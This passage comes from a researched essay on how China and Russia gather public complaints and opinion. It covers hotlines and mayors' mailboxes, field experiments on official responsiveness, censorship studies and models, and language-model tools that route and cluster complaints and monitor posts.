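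Mayors' mailboxes appeared in the early 2000s as part of a campaign to put government online, and by 2014 about 98% of China's 336 prefecture-level governments had one. The web page often shows the mayor's photograph and an invitation to write, but the mayor rarely answers personally. A general office receives the letter and passes it to the relevant bureau, which writes the reply.

Distelhorst and Hou also read 100 real letters that ten prefectures had posted on their websites. About a third concerned benefits such as pensions and health insurance, and most of the rest concerned infrastructure or regulation. Another 17% asked the government to intervene in an economic dispute. One writer described going to a mine to settle a disagreement with an employer and finding more than fifty thugs waiting. Only 4% alleged corruption, but officials had probably screened the letters before posting them,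 so the true share is probably higher.

Telephone hotlines began in the 1980s under the name "Mayor's Hotline", according to Ma Liang, a professor of government at Peking University. In the 2010s, cities merged their many public service lines into a single number, 12345.

### Who gets an answer

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes county officials reply. They looked for an online forum on every Chinese county's website and were able to post on 2,103 forums. In each post, an invented man asked the county for help. He and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was sick, and his son was in school. His residential committee had told him he did not qualify for the minimum livelihood guarantee (*dibao*), a cash payment to poor households.

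A quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. The others received it with an extra sentence or two. In one version, he said that people around him had the same problem and that, if the county couldn't help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". In another, he threatened to report the matter to higher officials. In a third version, he described himself as a loyal, long-standing Party member.

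| Version of the request | Counties | Any reply | Reply visible to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 519 | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | 525 | 42% | 32% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 531 | 40% | 26% |
| Loyal Party member | 528 | 36% | 25% |

Collective action means people acting together in public, such as in a protest or strike, rather than complaining individually. Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 16), and threatening to tell superiors raised it by 8. The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance. The 4-point effect of Party membership was not statistically significant, but the interval runs from about −2 to 10, so a modest benefit is still possible.

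The hint was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand expected it to have no effect. It did have one, which suggests that officials worry about even very small groups. They may worry that a protest would damage their careers, or that it would disrupt their work or their opportunities for graft. The experiment can't separate these motives.

Only the hint of collective action clearly increased public replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that when several people share a problem, one public answer takes less work than finding and contacting each of them. An official who fears a superior's attention would rather settle the matter quietly. The threat to tell superiors produced more useful replies, but also more evasive ones, such as a note that the request lacked an address.

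If a county answers threatening letters first, residents have a reason to make threats. They may learn to exaggerate, which would make it harder for officials to tell which complaints really come from an angry group.

Distelhorst and Hou tested the mayors' mailboxes by sending 1,225 letters in five rounds between July 2012 and August 2013. The invented writers included an unemployed person asking about poverty relief, a migrant worker asking about the minimum wage and a recent graduate asking how to start a business. They counted only replies that gave useful information or a contact who could provide it, and 43% of the letters received one.

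Similar experiments in democracies had found reply rates above and below that figure. American election officials answered 78% of questions about voter identification, American state legislators answered between 19% and 57% of letters depending on the topic, and local bureaucrats in Italy answered 33%. The comparison somewhat favors China because a prefecture has a large bureaucracy and serves nearly four million people on average, while an American state legislator has a small staff. Some of the American letters also asked for the politician's opinions, which politicians are often reluctant to give.

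Graduates who wanted to open a shop got helpful answers about as often as migrant workers did (45% and 46%), although few officials could have expected the graduates to riot. Distelhorst and Hou conclude that fear of protest can't fully explain why governments answer letters. They think governments answer harmless letters because people would otherwise stop writing, and governments would lose the information in all the other letters.

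The evidence for this is that reply rates were higher where people probably needed more from the government. Where farming's share of the economy was 10 percentage points larger, the rate of helpful replies was 3 to 12 points lower, depending on the statistical model. Officials replied more often in places with more strikes. Local government revenue made no difference after controlling for the other factors. These are correlations, and frequent strikes might simply make officials nervous about everyone.

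County officials may also answer online requests simply to get good evaluations. Chen and colleagues report that the offices handling these requests are evaluated on how quickly and thoroughly they respond. A clerk would therefore have a reason to reply even if nobody valued the information in the request. But the superiors who set up the evaluations must have wanted the requests answered.

Both experiments measured replies and could not test whether a poor family received its money. They are also more than ten years old, and much of the effort has since moved to the hotlines, where officials face stronger incentives.

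### Draft laws and trial balloons

Complaints arrive after something has gone wrong, but a government can look for objections before a law takes effect by consulting the public on a draft. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, posts many drafts on its website, usually for about a month. It reports how many people commented but does not publish the comments, so a person who objects to a clause can't tell from the website how many others object to it.

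China's legislature changed a draft revision of the law on minor public-order offences after public consultation. The version published in September 2023 would have let police detain people for wearing clothes or symbols that hurt the feelings of the Chinese nation. Legal scholars asked who would decide what hurt the nation's feelings, and many people criticised the clause on social media. About 99,000 people sent comments to the legislature. The second draft, in June 2024, dropped the phrase and instead covered clothing that glorifies wars of aggression. The law passed in that narrower form a year later.

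People outside the legislature can't tell how much the 99,000 comments contributed to its retreat. Lawmakers could also read the scholars' articles and the online posts, and they may have had doubts of their own. The case does show that the legislature will back down on a clause that many people dislike, at least when doing so does little harm to the Party's interests.

Officials can also float a proposal less formally, through a newspaper interview or a remark at a press conference, and drop it if the reaction is bad. Chinese officials talked about raising the retirement age for more than a decade, and the idea was unpopular every time. The legislature finally raised it in September 2024, acting within days and without publishing a draft for comment. By then leaders hardly needed a consultation to learn that people disliked the idea. They apparently used the delay to decide when to act and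 to settle on a gradual increase.

A government can sometimes learn more about a draft rule from share prices than from public comments. In December 2023, China's gaming regulator published draft rules to limit spending in online games. That day, shares in the gaming company NetEase fell by about a quarter, and shares in its larger rival Tencent fell by about 12%. The regulator promised to study the concerns, and a month later the draft disappeared from its website. Investors have no reason to flatter the government when they sell shares, so preference falsification affects share prices much less than it affects comments. But share prices reflect expected profits, so they would be of little help in gauging reaction to a law on clothing.

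Consultation can win support even if it doesn't change anything. The political scientist Rory Truex tested this in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017) by showing some Chinese internet users, chosen at random, the legislature's online comment system. Those who were less educated and had little access to politics became more satisfied with the regime and thought it more responsive, but educated users with political connections did not. If educated, connected people are also the best able to organise opposition, consultation wins support from people who are less of a threat to the regime.

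A government that consults the public mainly to look responsive has little need to read the comments. If it wants to learn from them, someone with the authority to change the draft has to read them.

### One complaint through Beijing's 12345 hotline

Beijing has gone further than most cities in tying complaints to officials' careers. In 2019 it began "Swift Response to Public Complaints", a programme built around the 12345 hotline. A woman in Chaoyang, the district with the most complaints, might call the hotline because the radiators in her flat are barely warm in January.

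When a resident calls 12345 about broken radiators, an operator records the problem and the address. Operators can immediately answer simple questions, such as when the heating season ends, and they settled about 64% of requests this way in 2025. Because the radiators need repair, the operator writes a work order, which goes to the responsible body. That may be a district department, a subdistrict office (the lowest level of city government), a city department or a state-owned company.

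The work order has a deadline, from two hours for urgent problems to fifteen days for complicated ones. Afterwards the hotline contacts her to ask whether anyone got in touch, whether the problem is solved and whether she is satisfied. Her answers count towards the response, resolution and satisfaction rates of the office that handled the case.

The city then ranks its districts and subdistricts by these rates, and Beijing's Party secretary reviews the results with the district secretaries at regular meetings. Ma, writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, says the lowest-ranked places are under strong pressure to catch up. If a subdistrict handles 1,000 work orders in a month, ten more dissatisfied callers lower its satisfaction rate by one percentage point. The head of the subdistrict therefore has a reason to fix the problems callers report, such as broken radiators, but also to get good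 ratings by other means.

Individual complaints can also lead to new policies. Each year Beijing picks about a dozen frequent complaints for a campaign called "One Issue per Month". In 2024 it chose 13, including shared parking and traffic around schools, and introduced 104 policies in response, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). The Beijing Forum on SRPC's conference report, *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024), describes a retired teacher who couldn't find a nearby nursing home for her mother-in-law. Others had the same problem, and the city later set up more than 1,000 neighbourhood eldercare stations. Only the city's own account of how complaints led to these policies is available.

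The hotline handled 24.195 million requests in 2024. The Beijing Municipal Administrative Service and Data Management Bureau (2026), which runs the programme, reports 25.802 million for 2025. It also reports that work orders fell by 15% to 9.388 million, but it changed the counting rules that year to exclude some complaints about companies, so the real change is unclear.

Beijing has about 22 million residents, so this is more than one request per person, but many of the callers live elsewhere. About 27% of requests in 2025 concerned online businesses such as ticket sellers, shopping sites and ride-hailing apps. Many of these companies are registered in Beijing, so customers all over China complain there. The total is therefore a poor measure of how unhappy Beijing's residents are. The counts for particular problems are more useful. Wage disputes, for example, produced 707,000 requests, which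 peaked in January, just before the Lunar New Year, when migrant workers traditionally expect to be paid before going home.

The city reports that 97.3% of requests were resolved in 2025 and 97.7% of people were satisfied, up from 53% and 65% when the programme began in 2019. Much of that rise may be genuine, because the city put a great deal of money and pressure behind the programme. But officials whose careers depend on a rating can also improve it by pressuring callers or having hard cases excluded. Once almost every office scores about 97%, small differences decide the rankings, and the scores no longer help leaders much in identifying the offices that perform badly.

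### What language models do on the hotlines

Chinese cities and their suppliers describe AI at almost every step of this process. Few of the descriptions come with a proper test.

The simplest task for software on a complaint line is transcription. In a 2026 notice on the Shanghai Government Procurement website, Shanghai's hotline invited bids for software to transcribe live and recorded calls. Other software can then use the text to draft the work order and suggest where to send it. A separate Shanghai tender covers both of these tasks, along with help on work orders that departments send back. Tenders are good evidence of what a city wants to buy, but not of how well the software works.

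*Research on Intelligent Classification and Self-Service Dispatch Based on Semantic Analysis*, a Chinese study, tested how well BERT and ERNIE could route work orders from the 12345 hotline. These language models, from Google and Baidu respectively, are older and much smaller than today's chatbots. The software put more than 84% of orders into the right category and successfully dispatched more than 75%. At a 75% success rate, about 2.3 million of Beijing's work orders in 2025 would have been misrouted at first. Software this accurate can usefully suggest to an operator where to send an order, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the operator.

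Newer models very probably do better. Guangzhou uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assign work orders, according to the magazine *Digital Economy* (2025). The hotline in Liaoning province added DeepSeek in February 2025, according to *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China*, in the state newspaper Global Times. Neither report gives an error rate.

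Suppliers' claims need particular care. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a government research institute, published 32 cases that agencies and companies had submitted themselves. In one, a company in Guangdong used DeepSeek to check how well hotline operators handle calls. Staff had previously reviewed less than 5% of calls, and the software reviews all of them, but the company does not report how often the software's judgement is wrong.

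Chongqing's system for sorting and tracking local incidents is credited with cutting repeat complaints by 40%, but there is no comparison with similar districts that lacked the system. Repeat complaints also fall when people give up on getting a problem fixed.

Language models can probably add most to what a government learns by clustering complaints. The software converts each complaint into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to complaints with similar meanings, and then groups the closest matches. One caller may say the tap water is yellow, another that it smells of metal, and a third that the washing came out stained. A search for one keyword would miss two of them, but a good model would put all three in the same group.

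An early-warning system then compares the size of each group with its usual size. Suppose a neighbourhood normally produces four complaints about water a day. If calls arrive independently, it will produce fifteen or more by chance about once in 50,000 days. A city that tracks 50 topics in 300 neighbourhoods makes 15,000 such comparisons a day, so a threshold of fifteen would cause a false alarm about once every three days, which an analyst could easily handle. A threshold of ten would cause about 120 false alarms a day, and the analyst would soon stop checking them. Real complaints also come in bursts, such as after a storm, so a working system would need to allow for the weather and the season.

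The Shanghai tender specifies this kind of analysis as a way to deal with problems before people complain. Ma also describes governments using AI to find patterns across topics, places and periods. Neither source gives evidence on how many problems such systems have caught early or missed.

Clustering also lets officials find people who share a problem before those people find one another. Without clustering, the invented man in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had to tell the county that others shared his problem. If forty workers separately report that the same builder has not paid them, the city can make the builder pay, or the police can visit the workers before they meet. Either way, the workers remain separated, which is why the government could safely invite complaints.

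It is unclear how widely all this is used. People's Zhongke Research Institute, which belongs to an AI company, counted more than 100 government bodies that had adopted DeepSeek in various services, but warned that some had done so because others had, and that a few had exaggerated the results. Zhang Xiaojin, who heads a Tsinghua University institute on digital government, told Zheng (2026) that the gap between cities was widening and that many hotlines still only answered calls and passed them on. Even in Beijing, some uses are modest, such as software that keeps operators' voices below 70 decibels, which a Tsinghua professor gave as an example at the 2024 conference.

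AI can also help governments collect more complaints. In a district of Suqian, in Jiangsu province, AI assistants in neighbourhood chat groups sort residents' opinions and forward them to the local workers responsible for each block, according to People's Daily Online's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026). A complaint made in one of these chats may now become a case without the resident calling anyone. It is unclear whether residents will complain as freely once they know this.

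### Complaints that nobody sent to the government

People express much of what they want on commercial platforms rather than through official channels. *The Digital Dilemma*, the opening chapter of Stockmann and Luo's *Governing Digital China* (2025), describes how these preferences reach the Chinese state. Users who dislike heavy censorship or careless handling of their data post less or move to a rival app. Companies notice because they depend on user activity, and they press the government for looser rules or resist its demands. Stockmann and Luo call this three-way relationship popular corporatism. It lets people give the government feedback through their use of platforms, without having to complain.

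Technology companies can also make it harder for the state to learn what people think. Stockmann and Luo find that large firms tend to censor less than smaller ones and are more reluctant to share user data with the state. A ministry that wants to know what people say on a platform may therefore have to bargain with the company for the data.

Russia uses a system called Incident Management to find complaints on social networks. Software from Medialogia, a Russian media-monitoring company, searches public posts on networks such as VKontakte for complaints about potholes, rubbish, hospitals and similar issues. Staff pass each one to the responsible agency, which is expected to reply within about a day, usually in public underneath the original post. For formal written appeals, a 2006 law gives officials 30 days to answer.

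In 2020, on President Vladimir Putin's instructions, Russia's regions set up Regional Management Centres. The centres combine social media posts with complaints from hotlines and the state services website, and show governors maps of where particular problems are accumulating. An organisation called Dialog coordinates them.

The Russian system should catch smaller annoyances than Beijing's hotline, and catch them sooner, because a Russian only has to grumble to friends on a public page, while a Beijing resident has to decide that a complaint is worth a phone call. But other people can already see the Russian complaints, so the system lacks the main advantage of a hotline, which is that other citizens don't hear the call. Officials may reply quickly in public partly to calm these other readers. Since 2022, when Russia made it a crime to "discredit" the army, people have also had good reason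 to keep some subjects off their pages, so a governor can learn a lot from the system about problems like potholes but very little about how people see the war.

Dialog helps governors find out what annoys people, but it also works to influence what people believe, which makes it harder to treat the centres simply as a public service. In September 2024 the United States Treasury sanctioned Dialog and its head, Vladimir Tabak, for their part in Russian disinformation campaigns.

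Less is known about how far the Russian system runs by itself. Software does the searching and some of the sorting, while people have generally checked the results and written or approved the replies. Dialog and regional officials have promoted neural networks for classifying complaints and drafting answers, but they run the system themselves, and there seems to be no published test of its accuracy, not even one as limited as the Chinese study of work orders. Missed complaints are also harder to detect than on Beijing's hotline, where an ignored caller can ring again, because someone whose post the software overlooks may never know that officials were looking for complaints online.

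## What censors remove, what they leave, and what the government learns

Unlike a call to a hotline, a complaint on social media is visible to other citizens. A post about a corrupt mayor can inform his superiors, but it can also show residents that others share their anger. By deleting only some posts, a government can try to learn about the mayor while hiding that shared anger from residents. In the example of the ten citizens, censors would let B write that the new policy is a disgrace but would remove any photograph of A's protest.

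Chinese censors seem to have worked roughly like this in the early 2010s. It is less clear whether anyone planned the approach or how much of it has survived.

### Saving posts before the censors reach them

In China, websites employ most of the people who delete posts, and the government can fine or close a site that deletes too little. In 2011, these censors read posts one at a time after publication and usually deleted the ones they objected to within a day. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts used this delay to save posts before they were deleted. Their software saved new posts from 1,382 blog sites and forums during the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly for deletions. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from a video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and analysed a random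 sample of 127,283.

Censors deleted about 13% of all posts. They deleted 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had judged most politically sensitive in advance, and 16% or 17% of posts on the others, a smaller difference than one might expect.

The event people were discussing mattered much more. King and his co-authors found 87 bursts of posts and traced each to a real event. They labelled an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or crowd, a person who had organised one before, or nationalist anger of a kind that had led to protests. During bursts about these events, the deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During bursts about government policies or other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

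They then compared posts that criticised the government with posts that supported it. For three events that could lead to collective action (Ai's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou over demolished housing), censors deleted about 80% of both kinds. For the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices, they deleted about 10% of both. Censors left up a post that accused the officials of a named city of greed and of keeping mistresses, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation rules.

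After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, people in Zhejiang province rushed to buy iodised salt because of a rumour that it protected against radiation. Censors deleted posts about the rumour, even though it had nothing to do with the Chinese government, because it was drawing crowds that the government did not control. The main exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they deleted at high rates all the time.

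The software could only save posts that had appeared, so it missed posts that a site blocked before publication and posts that people were too frightened to write.

### Writing the posts instead

The same researchers addressed the first of these gaps by writing their own posts. In *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), they opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013. Some posts concerned four current events with collective action potential, including one in which villagers in Fujian province had seized the local Party secretary during a dispute over land taken for a golf course. Other posts concerned policies and scandals that had not led to protests. The researchers wrote posts for and against the government on each event and assigned them to accounts at random.

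Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Opposing the government instead of supporting it made no clear difference in 11 of the 12 topics.

The researchers also set up a Chinese discussion forum to learn how a site's owner censors posts. They never opened it to the public. They rented server space, installed commercial forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to satisfy the authorities. Automatic review was off by default, but the owner could hold posts for review by keyword, user or internet address, and close the forum at certain hours. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, the researchers estimated that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

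Sites used these tools very differently. Two-thirds of the 100 sites in the experiment held at least some posts for review. These sites held 40% of all the posts the researchers submitted, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were blocked before publication.

The keyword filters were bad at choosing which posts to hold. They were only slightly more likely to hold posts about collective action, and they held somewhat more posts supporting the government than opposing it, because supporters and critics of an anti-corruption campaign both use the word "corruption". Government-run sites held the most, because their employees can lose their jobs over one dangerous post, while private sites want traffic. Stockmann and Luo found that large firms censor less than small ones, which also suggests that the rules users face depend on the site.

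Because of this inconsistency, when officials compare complaints on two sites, part of the difference may come from the filters. A filter that ignores whether a post is critical distorts the overall balance of opinion less than one that removes critics, but it can still hide a whole subject if the words people usually use to discuss it are on the list.

### How much bad news a ruler can afford

A ruler faces a similar choice with newspapers. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen modelled it in *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014). The steps below follow an earlier version, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009).

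The ruler first sets a limit on negative reporting, a salary for local officials and a penalty for any official whose town appears in a negative report. Each official then decides whether to take bribes. Some towns get into trouble, and more do when the economy is weak or their officials are corrupt. Journalists report on troubled towns until they reach the limit. The ruler punishes the exposed officials, and then each troubled town decides whether to revolt.

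The ruler gains from the reporting because it deters corruption that ordinary inspections miss. Suppose a bribe is worth 100,000 yuan and taking it raises an official's chance of exposure by 20 percentage points. A penalty worth 500,000 yuan is then just enough to deter him. If censorship cuts the added risk to 10 points, the penalty has to double. Lorentzen assumes that the burden of imposing a penalty grows faster than the penalty itself, so a freer press makes corruption easier to deter. But some honest officials who run troubled towns get punished too, and the ruler has to pay higher salaries to keep them.

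The risk is that people in troubled towns count the reports and realise how many other towns are in trouble. Suppose a troubled town gets a payoff of 70 from staying quiet, 100 from joining a successful revolt and 0 from joining a failed one. Suppose also that a revolt's chance of success equals the share of towns that join. If the troubled towns knew the true share in trouble, they would revolt whenever it was above 70%.

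Now suppose that any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. With no news, a troubled town takes its own trouble as a sign that trouble is common, and puts the chance that a revolt succeeds at about 67%. If the press reports freely up to a limit of 25% of towns and then stops, the town knows the true share is at least 25%, and its estimate rises to 70%. A limit of 25% is the highest that is safe. With a limit of 40%, the estimate would be 74%, and the towns would revolt whenever the reports stopped.

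| Towns in trouble | Towns reported under a 25% limit | Chance that a troubled town is reported | Revolt with a free press? | Revolt under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 100% | No | No |
| 60% | 25% | 42% | No | No |
| 80% | 25% | 31% | Yes | No |

The ruler hears about every troubled town in a good year, but in a bad year, when he has the most to find out, he prevents a revolt by giving up most of that information.

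The limit also depends on how desperate people are. If staying quiet is worth 80 to a troubled town, the ruler can safely allow reports on 56% of towns. If it is worth 68, he can safely allow reports on only 15%. Below about 67, even a total ban fails, because people assume the worst when they hear nothing. A ruler who adjusts the limit to social tension therefore gets much of the benefit of a free press without the danger.

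Chinese practice resembles the model in some ways. Lorentzen describes how the Party's Central Propaganda Department often lets journalists investigate a scandal for a while before stopping them, as it did after schools collapsed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Producers of an investigative programme on state television reportedly had a quota for negative stories. Journalists could investigate low-level officials but not the central leadership, which matters because the model works only if reporting stays local. The halted investigations don't confirm the model, however, because an office that was slow to react would also allow a few days of reporting before shutting a story down.

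In the model, the ruler doesn't learn what he censors. This assumption is reasonable for newspapers, since an editor won't send a reporter to investigate a story that the paper can't print. It fits social media less well, because a company can delete a post and keep a copy for the police. The government could then read posts that the public can't see.

Reading complaints online and then deleting them would probably not work for long. People whose posts keep disappearing have little reason to write more, just as a resident gives up on reporting a broken streetlight after a few ignored letters. Officials would also lose the comments and reposts that indicate how many others agree. Some platforms can make a post visible only to its author, which avoids the first problem until the author notices.

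### What officials could learn from Weibo

The economists Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, tested how useful the surviving posts would be to a government. They used 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, which they estimated to be about 95% of everything published there. They found more than 2.5 million posts containing keywords about protests and 382,000 containing keywords about violent clashes with the authorities, although they had expected to find very little about protests. In random samples, about a third of these posts were actually about such events.

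They compared the posts with a list of large protests and strikes from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster based in Washington. The table gives the average number of posts with the relevant keywords from users in the affected prefecture.

| Event | Ordinary day | Day before | Day of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent clash | 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Protest | 4.4 | 54.3 | 62.6 |
| Strike | 2.5 | 48.1 | 167.3 |
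| Anti-Japanese demonstration | 4.5 | 924.6 | 2,036.6 |
| Coal mine accident | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The coal mine accidents are a check on the method, because nobody can discuss an accident before it happens. The number of posts did not rise beforehand.

Qin and colleagues then tried a simple alarm that went off whenever anyone in a prefecture used one of the keywords. It gave a day's warning of 115 of 130 strikes and 42 of 43 anti-Japanese demonstrations between 2010 and 2012. But on a typical day the strike alarm would have flagged about 95 of the 316 prefectures (30%), and a strike on the list followed in one of them only about once every ten days.

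Someone would have to read the flagged posts to find the real warnings. The researchers estimated that this would take 2,080 hours for strikes over the three years, or about one person working full-time for a year, which is a small amount of work for a national government. When they read the posts from the 100 busiest cases, they found 14 strikes missing from their list, so some of the apparent false alarms were real. They did not run the alarm on protests against the government. They chose strikes and anti-Japanese demonstrations because censors were less likely to have removed posts about those events.

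Posts were a weaker guide to corruption. The researchers compared 200 officials who later faced corruption charges with 480 officials in similar jobs nearby who did not. Two to seven months before the charges, the accused officials appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that mentioned corruption, compared with 0.4 for the others. But most of the accused appeared in no such posts. Investigating everyone with at least one would have picked out 192 officials, of whom 67 later faced charges, and missed the other 133 who were charged.

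So 35% of the officials the rule picked later faced charges, compared with 29% of the whole sample. The rule is only slightly better than choosing names at random. It may be more accurate than these figures suggest, because some of the officials who were not charged may also have been corrupt. But far fewer than 29% of officials in general face charges, so applying the rule to all of them would produce many more false accusations for each correct one.

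The central government might also have let people attack officials whom it had already decided to remove, in which case the posts would reveal its plans rather than give it new information. Qin and colleagues checked for this in the case of Bo Xilai, a senior leader who fell in 2012. They found blanket censorship of posts about him and no build-up of corruption stories beforehand. But one very prominent case can't rule out this explanation for 200 mostly lower-ranking officials.

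An early warning can also help officials limit a protest without fixing the problem. In May 2013, residents of Chengdu used Weibo to call for a Saturday protest against a chemical plant. The city government saw the posts, declared that Saturday and Sunday working days, and ordered students to attend school. Only a few hundred people protested. On the same day, more than 10,000 people in Kunming protested against a similar project.

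### The same posts spread protests

Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that censors couldn't separate useful criticism from dangerous posts well enough for the government to get the information at little risk.

They asked whether a protest in one city made a protest in another more likely when Weibo users in the two cities were closely connected. They measured the connection by how often users in one city reposted messages from the other on unrelated subjects. Cities with close ties online also tend to have similar industries and many telephone calls between them, so both may have protests for other reasons. To allow for this, they measured how protests had spread between the same cities before Weibo opened in August 2009, and subtracted that pattern.

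When a protest occurred in one city, Weibo raised the chance of a protest elsewhere within two days by 34% of the average probability. For strikes, the figure was 21%. A protest about one cause, such as corruption, could also lead to a protest about another, such as pollution.

The effect on the largest waves of protest was greater. Just before Weibo opened, the biggest wave reached cities with about 4% of China's population in a single week. The estimated share for 2013 is 6% without Weibo and nearly 15% with it.

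Censors had removed nearly all the posts that gave a time and place to meet. Most of the remaining posts explained why people were protesting and expressed anger or sympathy, which a government would also want to read to learn what had gone wrong. In Kuran's terms, these posts could lower other people's thresholds for protesting by showing that someone had acted. They may also have shown that the authorities were tolerating protests that week.

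These millions of surviving posts don't necessarily conflict with the 80% deletion rate that King and his co-authors found. Their earlier study left out microblogs such as Weibo, and the Weibo data include some posts that censors later removed. Deletion can also come too late, after many people have seen a post. In a sample of Weibo reposts, 28% occurred within an hour of the original message and 75% within a day.

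### Which criticism, and whose

The political scientists Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, doubt that Chinese censors were as tolerant of criticism as the 2013 study suggests. They point out that many of the posts in that study appeared while the government was running consultation campaigns and asking people to criticise its proposals, so allowing that criticism was only a small concession.

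If, for example, half of the critical posts were invited and censors deleted none of them, an overall deletion rate of 10% would mean that censors deleted 20% of the uninvited ones. Gueorguiev and Malesky re-examined the study's data along with leaked or published censorship orders, and concluded that a more cautious version of the original claim is justified.

The 2014 experiment partly answers this objection. Its topics without collective action potential included a stock market crash and the investigation of a vice governor, and governments don't usually invite comments on either. Critical posts on these topics were censored no more often than supportive ones.

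Censors may also care about what a critic attacks. In *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018), about 60 Chinese media professionals judged invented content. They tended to tolerate complaints about public services and to block challenges to the Party's leading role. They were far more likely to block content that combined the two than a complaint about services alone. The sample was small, and people may not act at work as they say they would in a survey. But Talgatova cites several later studies, in China and elsewhere, in which censors removed political criticism that contained no call to act.

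Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to content. Chinese platforms also report some users to the government, and their choice of whom to report often depends more on who the users are than on what they wrote. A celebrity could get a visit from the police for a complaint that can stay up when someone with forty followers posts it.

The 2014 experiment could hardly have detected this, because the researchers posted from new accounts with no followers. Their results therefore apply best to unknown people, whom the state has least reason to fear.

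Targeting speakers would let a government keep hearing from ordinary users while preventing anyone from becoming a leader. But the government would no longer hear from well-known lawyers and journalists, who can collect dozens of separate complaints and explain what caused them. Few of the people who complained could do that themselves.

Local officials may also want to remove the posts that Beijing would find most useful. Qin and colleagues note that local politicians can use their own internet police to suppress bad news about their areas, even when the central government tolerates it. Few online complaints from a county could therefore mean that it is well run or that local officials are censoring heavily.

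### Less room since 2013

The evidence for relaxed censorship of criticism is old. The first deletion study covers 2011, the Weibo data end in 2013, and the experiment took place a few months after Xi Jinping became Party leader. Qin and colleagues report that the government tightened control of the media after 2013, and that the American organisation Freedom House ranked China last in the world for internet freedom from 2015.

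Some of the new rules dealt directly with how far posts spread. In September 2013, China's highest court and prosecutors' office announced that a person could face prison for a defamatory post if at least 500 people reposted it or 5,000 viewed it. Public discussion also moved from Weibo to WeChat, where people mostly talk in private groups. Around the 2017 Party congress, WeChat blocked even some neutral references to government policy, and it blocked messages mentioning Xi more often and for longer than other messages.

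Other decisions still followed the earlier logic. In April 2018, the authorities closed Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app with little political criticism. Its users had begun meeting in person and honking in code to recognise one another in traffic.

Lorentzen's published model offers one explanation for the tightening. If the internet gives people more information that the ruler can't control, the ruler may compensate by letting newspapers print less. The Weibo findings on protest waves would give a ruler good reason to do so.

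Tolerance has therefore probably narrowed, most clearly for criticism of Xi and for people with large audiences. People can still attack some policies, as they did in 2023 over the clause against clothing that hurts the nation's feelings. How much tolerance has narrowed is less clear, because none of these studies repeats the 2011 measurements on the same sites. A lower deletion rate today would be hard to interpret, since censors might have relaxed or people might have stopped writing the posts that censors used to delete.

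### Whether anyone planned it

None of these studies shows that China's leaders left criticism online in order to learn from it. King and his co-authors offered the idea in 2013 as speculation. In 2014 they added that there was no evidence showing whether a person or committee had designed the rules, or whether the pattern had emerged from the work of many separate censors. Qin and colleagues reason that the government must have seen some benefit in leaving the sensitive posts up, because it could have removed them.

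*A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* shows that such a policy would make sense in theory. The government in the model holds back on censorship so that it knows when to spend money on repression, and does not use the information to improve policy.

The criticism may have survived for less flattering reasons. In 2011, people had to read each post before deleting it, and a censor with limited time would sensibly start with posts about riots. Companies had a commercial reason to delete as little as they could. Leaders may also have thought that angry people who could complain online were less likely to do anything else. Government agencies spent heavily on software to track what people wrote, so they evidently found the posts useful, but they may still have preferred that nobody write them.

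An internal order would be much better evidence if it told censors to leave up criticism of local officials because superiors needed to read it. Automated censorship may also help separate the explanations. If software can judge every post for almost nothing and attacks on county officials still stay online, a shortage of censors can't be the reason.

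## Machine reading of public opinion, and how repression spoils the data

Software that can screen every post for censors can also summarise those posts for officials. In China, both state bodies and commercial firms systematically track online discussion for officials, a practice known as opinion monitoring (*yuqing*). Language models have made reading the posts faster and probably much cheaper. They have done less to reveal the opinions people are afraid to post, and an official who relies on the software may be worst informed in a crisis.

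### From a post to a report

ChinaFile's *Message Control* (2020) analysed about 3,100 notices in which Chinese government bodies sought monitoring software and services between 2007 and 2020. The buyers included courts, hospitals, tax offices and universities as well as police and propaganda departments. The notices are good evidence of what officials wanted, though some contain identical specifications, so those buyers may not have thought hard about the details.

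Suppose a driver in Beijing complains on Weibo that a traffic officer fined him even though he had parked legally. Monitoring software first has to find his post. A high court in Tibet wanted a system that covered at least 30,000 websites, 3,000 forums and 1,000 digital newspapers. Police in Zherong County, Fujian, wanted to collect new posts within three minutes, and ideally within one.

Next, the software sorts the posts by subject, place and tone, and selects which ones trigger an alert. One buyer asked for five triggers: many reposts, a sensitive keyword, an influential author, a website with a history of trouble, and a politically sensitive anniversary. The driver's post might set off an alert if a popular account reposted it.

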